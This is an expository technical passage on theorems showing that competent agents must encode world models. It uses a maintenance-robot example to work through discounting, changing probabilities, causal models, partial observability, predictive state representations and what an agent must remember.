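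A trap that the agent can avoid is less of a problem. If the robot falls into an open stairwell beside the corridor only when it takes a particular action, a perfect robot never takes that action, and its answers about repairs are still correct. The proof requires only that the robot can always get back after each outcome of the tested action, not that it can always get from any state to any other. But a robot that moves at random would eventually fall down the stairs, so random movement is no longer good enough.

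Some actions can happen only once, such as setting off a single-use fire extinguisher. Every query with two or more attempts at such an action has two impossible branches, so any answer is optimal. Single-use equipment and irreversible damage are common in realistic control problems, although Nayebi presents the communicating assumption as excluding permanently isolated regions and not realistic problems.

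### Infinite and continuous environments

In an infinite environment, an agent may never return to the tested state, even if every state is reachable from every other. Suppose a failed repair throws the robot one step down an endless conveyor belt. Each time the robot tries to step back towards the machine, it gets one step closer with chance 0.4 and otherwise ends up one step further away. It can reach every point on the belt, but it gets back to the machine only with chance 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If a successful repair leaves it beside a machine that is ready for another attempt, the formula gives the repair's success chance as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67), or about 0.39, instead of 0.3.

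If the two chances on the belt were both 0.5, the robot would be certain to return eventually, although its average journey would be infinitely long. The estimate would then be correct, because the goals have no time limit.

An infinite environment has an infinite transition table, so the observer can recover any single entry but never the whole table, even when the robot is certain to return. If an action has infinitely many possible outcomes, all but finitely many are too rare for queries of a given length to detect. The observer can still ask about a whole set of outcomes, such as "anywhere beyond the tenth step", because a sub-goal can be a set of states.

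In a continuous environment, where the robot can be any distance from the machine, it will generally never return to exactly the same position. The observer could divide the floor into regions and ask about attempts made anywhere in a region. But the chance of success may vary within the region, and the robot chooses where to stand. Suppose the chance is 0.2 at one edge and 0.4 at the other. The robot would repair from the good edge if it had bet on many successes and from the bad edge if it had bet on few. With a thousand attempts, it is almost certain to win either bet at every threshold from 250 to 350 successes. A robot with a failure rate of only 0.01 may therefore switch bets anywhere in that range, and longer queries would widen the range, as a fraction of attempts, towards the full 0.2 to 0.4.

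Smaller regions would reduce this error but require more queries. Proving this as a theorem would require assuming a limit on how quickly the probabilities vary from place to place. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a version of the theorem for infinite or continuous environments. Letcher and colleagues' experiments used continuous positions, but they relied on Q-values instead of choices.

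### Goals without a deadline

The goals set no deadline, so it doesn't matter that after a successful repair the maintenance robot waits 20 steps on average for another breakdown, while after a failed repair it can try again immediately.

Santiago Cifuentes points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that random movement is optimal for these goals only because there is no discount factor, so slow success is worth as much as fast success. He adds that his theorem for partially observable environments might be false under a time penalty, since its proof relies on random movement.

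Discounting also distorts the comparison between the two branches, even when the robot sees everything and plans perfectly. Suppose that success after t steps is worth γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. A pattern with many successes takes longer to complete, so it is worth less. In the formula for long queries, R then becomes the average discount over the journey back. Compared with a failure, a success has the extra factor

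0.05γ / (1 − 0.95γ),

which is the average discount for waiting until the next breakdown. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.83, so the estimate approaches 0.3 × 0.83/(0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7), or about 0.26.

| Discount factor γ | Extra factor for a success | Estimate from long queries (true p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The robot answers correctly in all of these cases, but the question it answers gives less weight to outcomes that take a long time to recover from. A fixed deadline would have a similar effect, because a pattern with many successes would be less likely to finish in time. An observer who knew γ could try to correct for it, but the waiting times depend on other entries in the table, so the observer would have to solve for all the entries together. The existing proofs don't show that this is possible.

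Most reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, so this matters for agents trained in the usual way. It also complicates the objection that the betting goals are unnatural because they require no skill at moving around. A time penalty would make that skill matter, but the agent's choices would then depend on more than the tested probability.

### Probabilities that change

The binomial formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose the machine wears out, so that each of the first fifty repairs works with chance 0.5 and each of the next fifty with chance 0.1. The mean and median number of successes in a hundred attempts are both 30, so a perfect robot switches at 30, as it would if every repair had a chance of 0.3. The observer therefore estimates 0.3, although no single repair had that chance. A query with fifty attempts would give 0.5, so an observer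 who tries queries of several lengths can notice that something has changed.

If the chance that a repair works depends on the time instead of the number of repairs, the robot can choose when to act, just as it can choose where to stand in a region. Suppose the chance is 0.5 by day and 0.1 by night. With no deadline, a robot that has bet on many successes can wait in the office until morning, and one that has bet on few can wait until dark. With a hundred attempts, a robot with a failure rate of 0.01 may switch bets anywhere from about 18 to 38 successes.

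The observer can deal with a repeating change by including it in the state. "Broken machine by day" and "broken machine by night" then become two states with their own probabilities, and the environment is stationary, finite and communicating again. This doesn't work for wear, because if the state includes how worn the machine is, the robot can never return to an earlier state and the environment is no longer communicating.

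Nayebi has a related result about memory, for an agent whose situation can belong to different regimes that look the same at the moment, such as a worn and an unworn machine. The agent faces the same bet in both regimes, but the right answers are opposite, and each right answer wins with probability at least 0.75. If the agent's average regret is 0.04, it can fail to distinguish the regimes in at most 12% of such cases. An agent that does well must therefore keep track of the regime when the right answer depends on it, but the result doesn't give the observer the transition probabilities in each regime.

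### Agents that adapt to known changes

The 2025 theorem is about one fixed environment and many goals. Richens and Everitt had earlier studied one objective and many changes to the environment. They modeled the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the variables.

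The changes are interventions, in which someone alters a variable from outside. A local intervention applies a fixed rule to the variable's value, for example setting it to "on", adding 2 to it or reversing it. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random with known probabilities. They tell the agent which change has occurred but don't let it retrain. An agent that can adapt without being told can also adapt when told, so adapting without being told requires at least the same knowledge.

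Their first theorem states that, in almost all environments, the optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the whole causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. One exception is an environment where a variable changes only how much another one fluctuates, and the utility depends only on the average. An agent could ignore such a variable without losing utility.

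The method resembles the search for k*. The observer gradually changes the weights of a mixture until the agent's best decision changes, then calculates a probability from the weight at which this happens. Suppose an agent has to guess whether the pressure in a boiler is high, and gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess. The observer offers it a mixture that forces the pump on with probability q and otherwise forces the pressure low. If a running pump makes the pressure high with probability 0.8, the probability of high pressure is 0.8q. The agent guesses "high" only when this is above 0.5, so its answer changes at q = 0.625. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 to recover 0.8.

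Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows the agent's expected utility to fall short of the best by up to δ, which is a difference, not a fraction as in the 2025 theorem. The error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links. A third theorem proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with little regret under such changes.

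Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To judge these patients' risks correctly without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that adapted equally well would need the same knowledge.

The premise is very demanding, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Training may not produce such an agent, because the same data can often fit several causal diagrams, and Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

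The 2024 theorems also exclude cases where the agent's decision affects the part of the environment that matters for its utility, such as the maintenance robot and most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the results to extend to these cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that they do in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also give conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one adaptable agent and use it to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

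### What a transition table reveals about causes

Even a perfect transition table lacks some of the information needed to adapt to changes. Richens and colleagues show this with a state of two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single step. Suppose X is the pump, Y is the pressure, and the chances one step after the robot presses a start button are as follows.

| | High pressure | Low pressure |
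|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pump off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In one boiler that fits this table, the pump starts half the time, and the pressure is high with chance 0.8 if the pump is running and 0.2 if it isn't. In another, the pressure rises half the time, and a pressure switch turns the pump on with chance 0.8 if the pressure is high and 0.2 if it is low. Both boilers produce the same four chances, so a perfect agent could give the same answer to every query about either one.

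If someone disconnects the pump, the pressure is high with probability 0.2 in the first boiler and 0.5 in the second. The boiler agent would have to know which boiler it had in order to guess well after this change. Almost every distribution over two variables is likewise compatible with either variable influencing the other.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For the robot, the extra knowledge concerns changes that its own actions can't make. If it had an action that disconnected the pump, the row for that action would show what happens to the pressure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the table holds some causal information of this kind, but leave open exactly how much an agent must know to meet their performance condition.

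The table can show the causal effects of the agent's own actions only under a further condition. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state that the probability of an outcome given an action is the effect of that action if actions are chosen at random or, more generally, if no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome. Otherwise the probability is only a prediction. Suppose repairs work with chance 0.5 in dry weather and 0.1 in damp weather, half of all days are damp, and the robot's state doesn't include the weather. If the robot has made repairs only on dry days, its record shows a success rate of 0.5. If it made repairs on randomly chosen days, the rate would be 0.3.

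Nayebi includes this condition in a corollary to his theorem on average regret. If choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, an observer can recover the effects of the agent's actions with the same error bound as before. If the two effects differ by at most some amount, the bound grows by that amount, which would be 0.2 in the weather example.

Nayebi places this result on the second level of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The first level covers what an observer can expect to see, the second what happens after an intervention, and the third what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Nayebi writes that the 2024 theorems reach the same level under much stronger assumptions about the agent. But his corollary covers interventions on the agent's actions, while the 2024 theorems cover interventions on every variable that influences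 the utility. He also notes that his result doesn't settle the causal relations between variables at the same time step.

The third level still can't be recovered in general, as the two environments with a hidden coin toss showed. The exception is an environment in which each action in each state has only one possible outcome, because the table then gives that outcome for every action, including the ones the agent didn't take.

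## Environments the agent cannot fully see

The weather in the last section changed the robot's chances but wasn't part of the state it could see. Most real environments have hidden parts like this, but the 2025 theorem covers only agents that see the whole state. Richens and colleagues list this as the theorem's first limitation and write that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

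When an agent cannot fully see its environment, what an observer can recover from its choices depends on whether its goals are about hidden states or about what it will see. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Cifuentes gives the agent goals about the hidden states and proves that an observer can still recover every transition probability between them. Nayebi (2026) gives the agent goals about what it will see, writes that low regret no longer reveals the underlying transition table, and proves that an observer can instead recover how likely the agent is to see various things.

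A partially observed environment has states, actions and transition probabilities as before, but at each step the agent receives only a signal, whose probability depends on the state. Suppose the maintenance robot's camera is blurred, so the robot can tell the office from the machine but not a broken machine from a working one. Its two signals are then "office" and "machine", and it has to choose its actions from its record of past signals and actions.

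### Goals about the hidden states

Cifuentes keeps the counting queries unchanged. The robot still has to bet on how many of its next ten repairs on the broken machine will work, although it can't see when the machine is broken or whether a repair has worked. In Theorem 3, he states that the bound for randomising agents with a failure rate below 1/2 holds exactly as before.

The proof builds on the fact that random movement is good enough for these goals, since a robot doesn't need to see to toss a coin:

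1. **The signals drop out.** A robot that tosses a coin for every action ignores its signals, so the chance of any sequence of states and actions doesn't depend on them.
2. **Random movement still completes the attempts.** As with a sighted robot, each attempt works with probability p, so a given pattern with r successes in n attempts has chance pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.
3. **No other robot does better.** A robot with a working camera could blur its own pictures and copy anything that the half-blind robot does. The best half-blind robot therefore can't beat the best sighted one, whose chance is also pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

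The two branches of a query therefore keep their binomial probabilities, and the agent's first action still shows which branch it considers more likely. For a deterministic agent, the 2025 bound also still holds at any failure rate below 1, because its proof uses only these probabilities and the agent's first action.

The original proof does not directly apply here because its best policy takes a fixed action in each state. Cifuentes shows the problem with an environment of three states and two actions. Two of the states produce the same signal, and getting from the first of them to the third state requires both actions. A deterministic agent that looks only at the current signal takes the same action in both of these states, so it never reaches the third, while an agent that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability 1.

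The agent can use memory instead of randomness. The half-blind maintenance robot could alternate between "walk" and "repair". If it is in the office, walking takes it to the broken machine, and its next action is a repair. If the machine is working, the robot stays beside it until it breaks down.

### Where the agent's competence would come from

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. It applies even if every state produces the same signal, so the agent never learns anything about where it is. For these goals, the agent only needs to know enough about p to choose the better bet.

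He also points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it. The half-blind robot might mend the machine three times in ten attempts and meet its goal, but it couldn't tell this from what it sees, so someone who can see the true state has to count the successes.

This makes the premise much more demanding than it was for a sighted robot. The next table describes a second environment that looks exactly the same to the half-blind robot as the running example. Where the figures differ, those from the running example are in brackets.

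| Present state | Action | Broken machine | Working machine | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken machine | repair | 0.684 (0.7) | 0.316 (0.3) | 0 |
| Broken machine | walk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Working machine | repair | 0.034 (0.05) | 0.966 (0.95) | 0 |
| Working machine | walk | 0.005 (0.05) | 0.95 | 0.045 (0) |
| Office | repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Office | walk | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot starts in the office, every sequence of signals has the same probability in both environments, whatever the robot does. For example, if it walks to the machine, repairs once and walks again, it sees the office with probability 0.63 in both. This is 0.7 × 0.9 in the running example and 0.684 × 0.9 + 0.316 × 0.045 in the second environment.

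The right answers to the counting queries differ, however. With a thousand attempts and threshold k = 308, the chance of at most 308 successes is about 0.72 in the running example and 0.31 in the second environment. A deterministic robot that had learned only from its own signals would open with the same action in both, no matter how much experience it had, so in one of them its chance of meeting the goal would be less than half the best possible.

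Cifuentes's theorem is still correct, because it assumes an agent that gives the right answers. But such an agent must have learned about the hidden states from something other than its signals. A designer could have stored the answers in the robot, for instance, or trained it in a simulator that rewards it according to the true state.

Cifuentes suggests avoiding these oddities by stating goals in terms of signals. An optimal agent then need not know the transition probabilities. If all states produce the same signal, for example, the best policies are the same whatever the probabilities, so the observer learns nothing about them. He leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

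### Predictive state

Goals about signals do reveal something else. Nayebi represents a system's state as a list of predictions about what an observer would see, with no reference to hidden variables. This approach goes back to *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001).

A test T consists of a sequence of actions and a set of signal sequences that count as success. For example, "walk, and see the office" is a test with one action. The test's success probability after a history h, written p_T(h), is the chance of seeing one of the successful sequences if the agent carries out the actions. The predictive state after h is the list of these probabilities for all the tests under consideration. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), the probabilities for all possible tests contain everything there is to know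 about the system's state.

The example of the half-blind robot shows why the history matters. Suppose the robot has just walked from the office to the machine, so the machine is certainly broken. It then makes some repairs and still sees "machine" after each one.

| Repairs since arriving | Chance that the machine is broken | Chance of success for "walk, and see the office" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
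| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The middle column refers to a hidden state and differs between the running example and its lookalike, while the last column is the same in both. A predictive state contains only figures like those in the last column.

Nayebi turns each test into a bet. After a history h, the agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed, the environment carries out the prescribed actions, and the agent wins if its report was right. The report doesn't affect the environment, so the agent no longer has to signal its choice with its first action. The agent also never has to return to an earlier state, so traps aren't a problem.

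Regret then limits how often the agent can bet wrong, by the same relation as in fully observed environments. Suppose the average regret is 0.04, and in 60% of the evaluator's cases the likelier outcome has a chance of at least 0.75. In those cases, the agent makes the worse bet at most 10% of the time on average. The evaluation has to include both tests that usually succeed and tests that usually fail, since otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer.

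The objection that the goals build in the answer applies even more strongly to these bets than to the counting queries. The agent's only goal here is to forecast correctly, so a competent agent is by definition a good forecaster of its own signals. The theorems also establish how much an observer can learn from such an agent's bets.

### Why yes-or-no bets are not enough

Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that even perfect answers to these bets may not reveal the probabilities. The proof uses a pair of environments with four hidden states each. Each environment works like a sealed machine with an indicator light that is off at first. Whatever the agent's first action is, the light then turns green with probability r or red with probability 1 − r, and it never changes again. In one environment r is 0.6, say, and in the other it is 0.9.

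Only two futures are possible: green forever, with probability r, or red forever. Any test therefore succeeds with probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, depending on which futures count as success. Since r is above 0.5, the best answer is "yes" if green counts and "no" if it doesn't. A perfect agent therefore gives identical answers whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, although it should be much more confident when r is 0.9.

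The two environments have the same transition table and differ only in how likely the machine is to start in the hidden state that leads to green. Proposition 1 is therefore about recovering predictions, and it doesn't contradict Cifuentes's theorem about recovering transitions. That theorem also doesn't apply here, because the machine can never return to its first state.

If the agent could restart the machine, a single yes-or-no bet, such as "at most 75 green lights in a hundred", could cover many restarts. The best answer would be "yes" at r = 0.6 and "no" at r = 0.9. Goyal and Yadav take this approach in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process). They use resets to bring about the same history repeatedly, and conclude that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of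 goals must encode a model that predicts its signals.

Goyal and Yadav also show that the resets can be imperfect. The observer can accept any history that leaves nearly the same probabilities over the hidden states. This adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples. For the half-blind robot, ten and eleven repairs after arriving are almost equivalent, since the machine is still broken with probability 0.154 after ten and 0.150 after eleven.

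### Bets against lotteries

Nayebi's own solution works without resets. The observer offers the agent a choice between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. A perfect agent bets on the test if the test's success probability is above λ and takes the ticket if it is below. The observer uses K lotteries, with winning chances 1/(2K), 3/(2K), and so on up to 1 − 1/(2K). The estimate of p_T(h) is the agent's probability of choosing the test, averaged over the K lotteries.

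With ten lotteries, the chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. In the environment with r = 0.6, a perfect agent bets on the green light rather than on any of the six lotteries with chances up to 0.55, so the estimate is 0.6. In the environment with r = 0.9, it bets on the green light rather than on any of nine lotteries, so the estimate is 0.9. For the half-blind robot after one repair, the true chance of "walk, and see the office" is 0.63 and the estimate is 0.6.

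For an imperfect agent, Theorem 3 gives

mean squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

The squared error and the regret are averaged over the histories and tests in the evaluation, and the regret is also averaged over the lotteries. The proof finds the least regret an agent could have while shifting the observer's estimate by d. An agent that chooses wrongly between a test with chance p and a lottery with chance λ has regret |p − λ|. To shift the estimate by d, it has to choose wrongly on about dK lotteries, and its regret is smallest when these are the ones closest to p, where the regret ranges from 0 to d. Averaged over all K lotteries, the regret is about d²/2. The squared error is therefore at most about twice the average regret, and the term 1/(4K²) covers the gaps between lotteries.

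The table gives the square root of the bound, which limits the root-mean-square error.

| Lotteries K | Average regret 0 | Average regret 0.001 | Average regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.14 |

With one lottery, the observer learns only whether the chance is above or below 0.5, as with the yes-or-no bets. Ten lotteries are enough to get a useful estimate from a perfect agent. At an average regret of 0.01, going from ten lotteries to a hundred hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the agent's mistakes.

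An agent can make errors nearly as large as this limit allows. If it takes a probability of 0.95 to be 0.81, it chooses wrongly only against lotteries whose winning probability lies between those values, and its average regret is about 0.01. The same error would produce an average regret of about 0.14 on long counting queries. Lottery bets don't magnify small errors this way because each concerns a single run.

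They need very few assumptions. An observer can use them for any history and any test, without knowing how the environment works or how many hidden states it has. Nayebi therefore thinks they might suit the most advanced AI agents in open-ended real-world settings. But the observer has to ask K questions for each combination of history and test, and gets one number for each combination.

### From separate predictions to a compact model

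To predict the results of untested plans, the observer needs a rule for updating its predictions after each action and signal. Littman and colleagues proved that every system with finitely many hidden states has a linear rule that needs no more predictions than there are hidden states. The tests that supply these predictions are called core tests. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) shows that predictive state is more general than finite hidden-state models, because it can also describe systems that none of them fit.

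For the half-blind robot, three core tests are enough:

- A: walk, and see the office;
- B: walk, and see the machine;
- C: repair, and see the office.

After any history, the chance of the longer test "repair and see the machine, then walk and see the office" is

0.695 × chance of A + 0.045 × chance of B − 0.045 × chance of C.

When the robot has just arrived at the machine, the three chances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the formula gives 0.63. After one repair, the chances are 0.63, 0.37 and 0, and the formula gives 0.45. Both results match the earlier table.

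Nayebi's Theorem 4 shows how to find such coefficients from an agent's bets. After each of several histories, the observer uses lotteries to estimate the chance of each core test, and of each core test preceded by each possible pair of action and signal. The observer then solves linear equations to get the coefficients. The robot has two actions and two signals, so this takes 15 tests after each of three histories, or 45 estimates. The errors in the coefficients shrink to zero as the average regret and the gaps between lotteries do.

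The conditions are strict even in this tiny environment. For the three histories "still in the office", "just arrived at the machine" and "many repairs later", Theorem 4 gives a guarantee only if the average regret is below about 0.0008, however many lotteries the observer uses. The observer must also know a suitable set of core tests beforehand. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* calls finding such a set the discovery problem, which Theorem 4 doesn't address. Nayebi expects the method to work mainly in restricted settings that the observer can reset.

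The resulting model predicts the signals for any plan, but it doesn't determine the hidden transition probabilities. The running example and its lookalike have exactly the same coefficients, although repairs succeed with probability 0.3 in one and 0.316 in the other.

### What the agent has to remember

A sighted robot can answer every counting query from the current state alone. The half-blind robot sees "machine" both when it has just arrived and after five repairs, but the chance of "walk, and see the office" is 0.90 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. To bet well, it has to remember something about the repairs.

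Nayebi's Theorem 5 treats the agent's memory as any summary of the history on which its bets depend. If the memory is identical after two histories, the agent bets with the same probabilities after both. When the right bets are opposite, its probabilities of betting wrongly after the two histories add up to 1. If each right bet wins with probability at least 0.75, the agent's regret averaged over the two histories is therefore at least 1/3.

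More generally, suppose an evaluator draws pairs of histories with the same last signal, together with a test. Let q be the share of draws in which the right bets are opposite and this clear, but the agent's memory is the same after both histories. The average regret is then at least q/3. The limit on how often an agent can confuse a worn machine with an unworn one is a special case. The theorem doesn't determine the form of the memory. The robot could keep a count of its repairs or an estimate of the chance that the machine is broken, and it could forget any detail that never changes a clear bet.

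Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem for agents that act instead of betting. Their agent is in one of several domains, which share the same states but can have different transition probabilities, and nobody tells it which. Suppose that two domains require different actions in the same state for the same goal. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, the distributions of its memory in that state must differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. The difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For each domain, η is

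the agent's shortfall / (chance of reaching the state × discount at that time × value lost by a wrong action).

For example, if the shortfall is 0.01, the agent is certain to reach the state, the discount is 0.9, and a wrong action loses 0.2, then each η is about 0.06 and the distance is at least 0.89.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the values of a set of probe goals. Like the work on Q-values, this requires access to more than the agent's choices.

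ForkWorld, a small grid used to test the idea, has a corridor that leads to a fork, with the goal at the end of one arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects. After training, an agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, below the 50% expected from guessing. The contradictory training signals often left it dithering at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and an agent without memory that was told whether the actions were swapped always succeeded.

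When the agents first reached the fork, a classifier applied to their internal activations could not identify which domain they were in. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without. This shows that useful memory forms once the agents have something to remember. It doesn't test the theorem's bound, though, because no agent can know the domain on its first arrival. Trying the wrong arm loses a few steps, and that shortfall is already too large for the theorem to apply there.

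### Hidden dynamics or predicted signals

What an observer can recover in a partially observed environment therefore depends on the agent's goals.

| The agent's goals | What the observer recovers | What the observer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting queries about hidden states | Every transition probability between hidden states | A way to check the agent's competence without seeing those states |
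| Yes-or-no bets on future signals | Which outcome of each test is likelier | How likely it is |
| Bets against lotteries | The chance of each test after each history | Predictions for other tests and histories |
| Lottery bets on core tests and their extensions | A rule that predicts the signals for any plan | The hidden transition table |

Nayebi sums up the difference by describing Cifuentes's result as one about "fully observed goals", even though the agent doesn't fully observe its environment.

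The difference matters most for events that never affect what the agent sees. Suppose one repair in ten leaves a valve open behind the machine until the robot next walks away, and none of the robot's signals depend on the valve. We can then learn nothing about the valve from the robot's bets on its signals, however good those bets are. Counting queries about the valve could recover the one-in-ten rate, but only if the robot answers them correctly, and the robot couldn't have learned to do that from its own signals.
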